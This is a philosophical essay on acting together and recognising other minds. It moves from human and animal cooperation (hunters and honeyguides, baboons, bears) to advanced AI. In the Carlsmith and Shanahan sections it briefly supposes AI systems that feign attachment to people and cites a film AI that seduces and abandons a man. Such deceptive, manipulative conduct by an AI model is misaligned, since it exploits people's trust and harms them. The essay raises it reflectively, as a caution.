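| Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other | Sam walks backwards, so Nora warns him about the steps | Each responds to the other's calls, perhaps without intending to cooperate |
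| Each keeps the intention only as long as the other does | If Sam gives up, Nora puts down her end | If either gives up, the other has little reason to continue the hunt |
| All this is out in the open | Each can tell what the other intends | The hunter can guess what the bird is doing, but probably not the reverse |

"Together" in the first condition is meant only in the weak sense in which two strangers on the same plane travel together, because otherwise the definition would be circular. The fourth condition explains how Nora can intend something that depends on Sam, whom she doesn't control. She knows that he will probably continue if she does, so she can be fairly confident that the table will get upstairs if she acts on her intention.

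Nora may want a desk in her bedroom, while Sam wants a clear hallway. On Bratman's account, they can act together for different reasons, so they don't need a shared goal. They do need a good deal of interpretive understanding, because each has intentions about the other's intentions. These intentions can be tacit. Nora may never think about fitting her plans to Sam's, as long as she is disposed to adjust hers when their plans clash.

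The hunter and the honeyguide probably don't meet Bratman's conditions, but they could still be acting together. Bratman claims only that his conditions are sufficient, so something simpler might also be enough.

### The right to complain

*A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert, 2022) argues that people who act together owe it to each other to continue. In one example, Marta and José are walking to the bank together when José suddenly stops. Marta has the standing to demand that he keep going, which a passer-by does not obviously have. José is at fault if he drops out without Marta's agreement, unless they understood from the start that either could leave at will.

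Gilbert traces this standing to a joint commitment. Each person openly expresses readiness to be committed together with the other, and both know this. They are then committed to pursuing the goal "as a body", which means acting, as far as they can, like a single agent with that goal. Neither can cancel the commitment alone. Each can call the other to order because each helped determine what both ought to do.

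On Gilbert's view, a pair can have a goal that neither member has. Marta may secretly plan to start a quarrel halfway to the bank, and José may plan to complain about his knee, each hoping they will turn back. Getting to the bank is still their collective goal. Gilbert's account therefore depends less on shared goals than Bratman's, which requires each person to at least intend the joint activity.

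Bratman agrees that people who act together often have obligations to each other, but he thinks these come from promises, reliance and ordinary morality. Two admirers of Ayn Rand, the novelist who championed self-interest, could play in a quartet after insisting that nobody owed anybody anything. It also seems odd that someone bullied into taking part in a task would owe it to the bully to carry on. Gilbert responds to the worry about immoral projects by saying that the obligation isn't a moral one. Two burglars can have the standing to make demands of each other, even though they should neither make nor meet them.

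*Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency*, a response to Bratman's lecture, adds that people can cancel their personal intentions whenever they like, so a structure made only of these intentions may not be stable. This is a serious problem for a partnership that lasts for years. It matters less when two people are carrying something heavy on a staircase, because both want to be rid of the weight.

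Any joint commitment between hunters and honeyguides probably exists only in the hunters' minds. A hunter's call and the bird's answering chatter do look a little like two parties expressing readiness, and hunters who expect a cheated bird to lead them to a snake treat it as a partner with the right to complain. But the evidence suggests that honeyguides don't punish anyone.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello combines elements of both theories in his account of shared intentionality. He calls a joint goal and a joint commitment the essential ingredients of collaboration, in a passage quoted in Butterfill's *Joint Action and Development* (2012). The partners also attend to the task together and understand each other's roles. *Shared Intentionality*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes how little it takes to make the commitment. One person asks "Want to?", the other says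 "Sure", and each may then rebuke the other for doing a poor job or keeping too much of the proceeds.

Nora and Sam fit this account easily, since they could swap ends and would expect to split a tip. The honeyguide performs its own role well but shows no sign of understanding the hunter's, and it keeps guiding people who leave it very little wax. Tomasello thinks that other apes lack shared intentionality too. In an experiment he published with Felix Warneken and Frances Chen in 2006, an adult abruptly stopped during a joint task or game. Children of 18 and 24 months often tried to get the adult to start again, but none of the three young chimpanzees did. The chimpanzee sample is small, but the difference is what Tomasello's account predicts.

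### Me plus something else

Vesper, Butterfill and colleagues (2010), in *A minimal architecture for joint action*, describe how little agents might need to represent to act together. When two people lift a picnic basket by its two handles, one of them needs to represent the goal of getting the basket into the car and her own task of raising her handle. She must also realise that her task won't achieve the goal without some further contribution, X. She doesn't have to represent what X does or think of X as having intentions. Vesper and colleagues call this "ME + X".

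She then monitors whether the basket is rising as it should and predicts what will happen next. If prediction is hard, she can make coordination easier by moving in a more regular or exaggerated way. In one experiment, pianists playing duets raised their fingers higher and synchronised their head movements more when they could hear less of the music.

Chimpanzees may cooperate in this minimal way. In another experiment, two of them could reach a shelf of food only if they pulled both ends of a rope at about the same time. They succeeded, and they chose the better of the available partners. But a chimpanzee could time its pull just by waiting until the rope went tight, using its partner as a "social tool".

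People usually do more than the minimal account requires. Adults tend to keep track of the task of the person beside them even when it slows them down. Similarity also helps. People seem to predict others' movements partly by simulating them with their own motor systems, and pianists keep better time with recordings of themselves than with recordings of someone else. A partner with a very different body would be harder to predict this way, so signals and exaggerated movements would matter more.

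Butterfill reaches a similar conclusion from child development. Children start doing things jointly with adults at around their first birthday, and some psychologists think that this helps them learn about minds. If joint action required intentions about other people's intentions, children would already need much of the understanding that joint action was supposed to give them. So if those psychologists are right, some joint action must be simpler. Butterfill thinks it is enough that:

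- both agents' actions are directed to a single outcome;
- each can identify the other;
- each expects the other to act towards that outcome;
- each expects the outcome to result from both their efforts.

Butterfill calls this a "shared goal", although neither agent has to want the outcome for its own sake. Nora and Sam clearly have one. The hunter and the honeyguide may have one too, if the bird expects the hunter to open the nest. If it expects nothing and just follows a routine, the hunt is more like ants stinging a large insect to death. Each ant's behaviour is organised around the same outcome, and their combined stings kill the insect, but no ant has to anticipate what the others will do.

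These conditions don't guarantee coordination. Suppose two children each want to wipe a table without the other's help. Each may expect the other to wipe it too and still try to sabotage the other's efforts.

If the minimal accounts are right, agents can act together while only using each other. A chimpanzee that treats its partner as a tool can still take part in a joint action, and X, whatever the action needs besides the agent's own efforts, doesn't even have to be an agent. A sailor who needs the wind to reach harbour also realises that her own efforts aren't enough, but nobody would say that she has a relationship with the wind.

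The minimal accounts also leave out much of what makes a partner worth having. Carpenter (2009) gives the example of two people who go to lunch together. If one of them sees someone they would rather eat with, they can't just leave without apologizing. Goals, monitoring and prediction don't explain why. The minimal mechanisms also work best for tasks already under way. Butterfill argues that when partners are unfamiliar or their aims are new, coordinating plans generally requires thinking about each other's intentions. Two very different agents might therefore manage to lift a table together when they first meet but struggle to arrange to lift another one next month.

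Even the most demanding theory of acting together doesn't treat it as a form of respect. Bratman points out that people can torture someone together. Nora could share an intention with Sam and keep all her commitments to him, yet not care how his life goes.

### "You" and "it"

Two people can also acknowledge each other without doing anything else together. Gilbert (2007), in *Mutual Recognition, Common Knowledge, and Joint Attention*, describes sitting in a library when a man takes the seat opposite. Each knows the other is there. Then she catches his eye, they nod and smile, and they go back to their books. Neither has learned anything new, but they now jointly acknowledge each other's presence, which Gilbert calls mutual recognition. Both people must express this acknowledgment, so nodding at someone who is asleep isn't enough.

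People can nod to each other without committing to care about each other's ends. The philosopher Martin Buber describes a deeper way of relating in *I and Thou* (1923). He distinguishes relating to something as an "it", which means observing, classifying or using it, from relating to it as a "you", which means meeting it as a whole rather than treating it as a collection of qualities or a means to something. Buber thinks the person is different too, because the "I" who meets a "you" is not the detached "I" who inspects an "it".

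Buber's examples include a tree and a cat as well as people. A man looking at a tree can see it as a picture, a member of a species or an instance of chemical laws, and the tree is then an "it". He can also be drawn into a relation with this particular tree, which is then a "you". Buber describes a house cat whose glance seemed, for a moment, to ask whether he was concerned with it. He thinks that every "you" must become an "it" again, and that nobody could live without treating things as "it". So he doesn't object to trade, since a shopkeeper can count a customer's money and still briefly relate to the customer as a "you".

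Buber's encounter differs from recognition, which here means treating another's ends as counting for their own sake. Nora could provide for Sam's ends in her will without ever meeting him as a "you", and a brief encounter with a stranger may not change what either of them does next. Still, encounter and recognition naturally go together, because it is hard to give weight to the ends of something one sees only as a resource.

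Buber's descriptions are all from his side. The primatologist Barbara Smuts tried to describe being on the receiving end. In *Encounters with Animal Minds* (2001), she recalls how wild baboons in East Africa fled when she first approached them. Field researchers often tried to act as if they weren't there, but Smuts found that among baboons, ignoring a neighbour is rarely neutral. She learned to notice the signals baboons gave each other and to send some back, changing how she walked, sat and used her eyes. Eventually, when she came too close, the baboons gave her dirty looks instead of running away, and she moved back.

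Smuts thinks that the baboons had stopped treating her as an object to avoid and begun to treat her as a social subject they could communicate with. This is a reasonable inference, since a dirty look only works on someone who can respond to it. It shows that members of different species can respond to each other, but not that the baboons cared about her research or about her. In an earlier essay, Smuts says that a personal relationship with an animal depends on each side relating to the other as an individual whose experience of the relationship affects how it goes. It doesn't depend on crediting the animal with human traits.

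### Gentleness without trust

*Gentleness and the artificial Other* (Carlsmith, 2024) starts from the hope of meeting a new kind of mind, and not merely surviving it. Advanced AI systems are often compared to a second intelligent species, more powerful than people. Carlsmith accepts that this is a good reason for fear, but he regrets how much the comparison leaves out, because meeting such a species would also be a time for wonder and dialogue.

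Carlsmith's model is the documentary *My Octopus Teacher*, in which the filmmaker Craig Foster dives daily in a kelp forest off South Africa and a wary octopus gradually gets used to him. One day he moves his hand slightly towards her and she reaches out an arm to touch it. Later she rests on his chest. Carlsmith admires Foster's gentleness and how he seeks contact with something strange without forcing it. Foster had little to fear from an octopus, so Carlsmith adds the film *Arrival*, in which people approach much more powerful aliens with some of the same reverence.

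Carlsmith felt something similar when he first used GPT-3, an early language model, and wanted to ask it, "what are you?" He thinks people tend to answer this question badly, either by treating the system as a person or by saying that it is "just" statistics or software, as if that made it as familiar as a calculator. He proposes "fellow creature" as a possibility to consider alongside "tool" and "competitor", without claiming that such systems are conscious.

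Another documentary, Werner Herzog's *Grizzly Man*, serves as a warning. Timothy Treadwell spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska. He petted them, talked to them and filmed them at close range, and he refused to carry bear spray or put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003, a bear killed and ate Treadwell and his girlfriend. One of the men who cleared the site thought Treadwell had behaved as if the bears were people in bear costumes. Herzog studied the footage and saw only indifference and a mild interest in food in the bears' faces, not kinship or mercy.

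Carlsmith says bears are fellow creatures and good candidates for moral concern, "even if they do not bow back", so he doesn't fault Treadwell for caring about them. Treadwell's mistake was about what he could expect in return. Recognising that an enemy soldier has fears and an anxious mother, or that a murderer has an inner life, doesn't require anyone to surrender to the soldier or abolish prisons. People can see another creature as a fellow being and as a danger, and act on both facts, which Carlsmith calls the art of "both".

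Gentleness is a way of treating another agent, and it doesn't require trust, which is a prediction of how that agent will behave. A visitor to Alaska could carry bear spray, keep her distance and still refuse to harm a bear for fun. Gentleness and caution conflict when a precaution harms the other side. Treadwell once used bear spray and felt terrible about the pain he thought it caused. Carlsmith's essay doesn't offer a rule for weighing such pain against safety.

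He expects the problem to be harder with AI. Treadwell may have seen bears as people in bear costumes, but AI systems will wear human costumes, because developers train them to seem human and because the systems may gain by appearing more attached to people than they are. Herzog's picture of a blank, indifferent machine could also be wrong, since an AI that was trying to kill people might still be conscious and might understand them very well.

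### Mistaken and one-sided recognition

Treadwell's case suggests that a feeling of recognition may be projection. Buber reports a possible example from his childhood. When he was eleven, he used to stroke a horse on his grandparents' estate and felt in touch with something wholly other that accepted him. One day he became aware of how much he was enjoying his own hand, and the experience changed. The next day, the horse didn't raise its head when he stroked it, and he felt judged. A few years later, he no longer thought the horse had noticed anything.

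Peaceful years together don't rule out projection. If the risk of a fatal attack were 5 percent each summer, someone who camped among bears for twelve summers would have a 54 percent chance of surviving them all. Twelve quiet summers would therefore be weak evidence that the bears had accepted him. Smuts had better evidence because the baboons' behaviour changed in a specific way when she changed hers, and she could check whether moving back had the effect she expected. A person who wants to avoid projection should look for evidence that could count against their interpretation, including signs that the other would like to be left alone. Such tests are much better at showing that the other responds to the person than that it cares about them.

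A different objection is that respect may require admitting that we don't understand. Someone who claims to truly understand a bat, a bear or an AI system may be fitting it into human categories, and someone who says an AI system is "just" a machine may be making the same mistake. Nagel's argument about bats supports some modesty about such claims. Buber's account is compatible with that modesty, since meeting a "you" isn't the same as having a theory about it.

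But respect requires more than admitting ignorance. If a keeper leaves a whining lamp in a bat's enclosure because nobody can know what the bat feels, that modesty is an excuse, since the bat's behaviour still shows what it avoids. Smuts could treat the baboons with respect partly because she had studied them closely enough to know when to back off.

The hardest objection to answer is that a relationship may matter enormously to one party and not at all to the other. Carlsmith recalls a woman who loved a man so strongly that she thought she saw the same feelings in his face, and only slowly realised that he didn't love her. She did love him, but they never had the mutual relationship she believed in. If recognition requires each side to give weight to the other's ends, Treadwell's relationship with the bears doesn't meet that standard, however sincerely he cared for them. The same would be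 true if a person were devoted to an AI companion that had no regard for anyone.

One-sided care can still be worthwhile. Parents care for a newborn who can't yet value their goals, and a nurse may sit with a patient who will never know it. Neither makes Treadwell's mistake of expecting something back. One-sided care becomes dangerous when people risk their safety or savings on the assumption that it will be returned. Those who receive care may also have moral claims that don't depend on their returning it. If bears can suffer, their indifference to people doesn't make it acceptable to hurt them.

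### Judging a mind by meeting it

If people can be so wrong about whether another being is conscious, they need some way to tell. Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics, discusses this problem in the essay *Conscious exotica* (2016) and the paper *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024). Drawing on Wittgenstein, he rejects the idea that consciousness is hidden inside a creature and that others can only guess at it. People normally treat their friends as conscious as part of living among them, without having to infer that they are. Shanahan thinks that with a mind very unlike ours, we would have to engineer an encounter by finding or building a way to interact with it in a shared world.

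Octopuses pass this test fairly easily. A diver and an octopus can look at the same crab, reach for the same object and get in each other's way. People who spend time with octopuses readily come to treat them as fellow creatures. A chatbot that only exchanges text doesn't share a world with its users in this way. Shanahan suggests thinking of its talk as role play, in which the system produces what a certain character would say.

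But behaviour in an encounter can mislead. Carlsmith mentions a film in which an AI with a woman's body makes a man fall in love with her, then leaves him trapped behind glass without even glancing at him. He had encountered her in a shared room and still misjudged how she regarded him, though he might have been right that she was conscious. Shanahan's test concerns whether there is a mind to meet, and passing it is little evidence that the mind wishes anyone well.

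Behaviour can mislead about consciousness too. A system trained on human writing will produce descriptions of loneliness whether or not it feels lonely, so those descriptions are poor evidence. An octopus's touch is better evidence, because nobody trained wild octopuses to win people over. Shanahan expects people's judgements to develop beyond first impressions as they interact with a strange being, study how it works and discuss it with each other. Studying how it works is especially important when the being has learned its behaviour from us, though it may not settle the question for those who accept Nagel's argument.

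Encounters can also lead people to see too little in another agent. Herzog looked for mercy in the faces of bears and found a blank stare, but bears didn't evolve to show their feelings to humans. People might see even less in a mind that had no face or took a week to answer a question.
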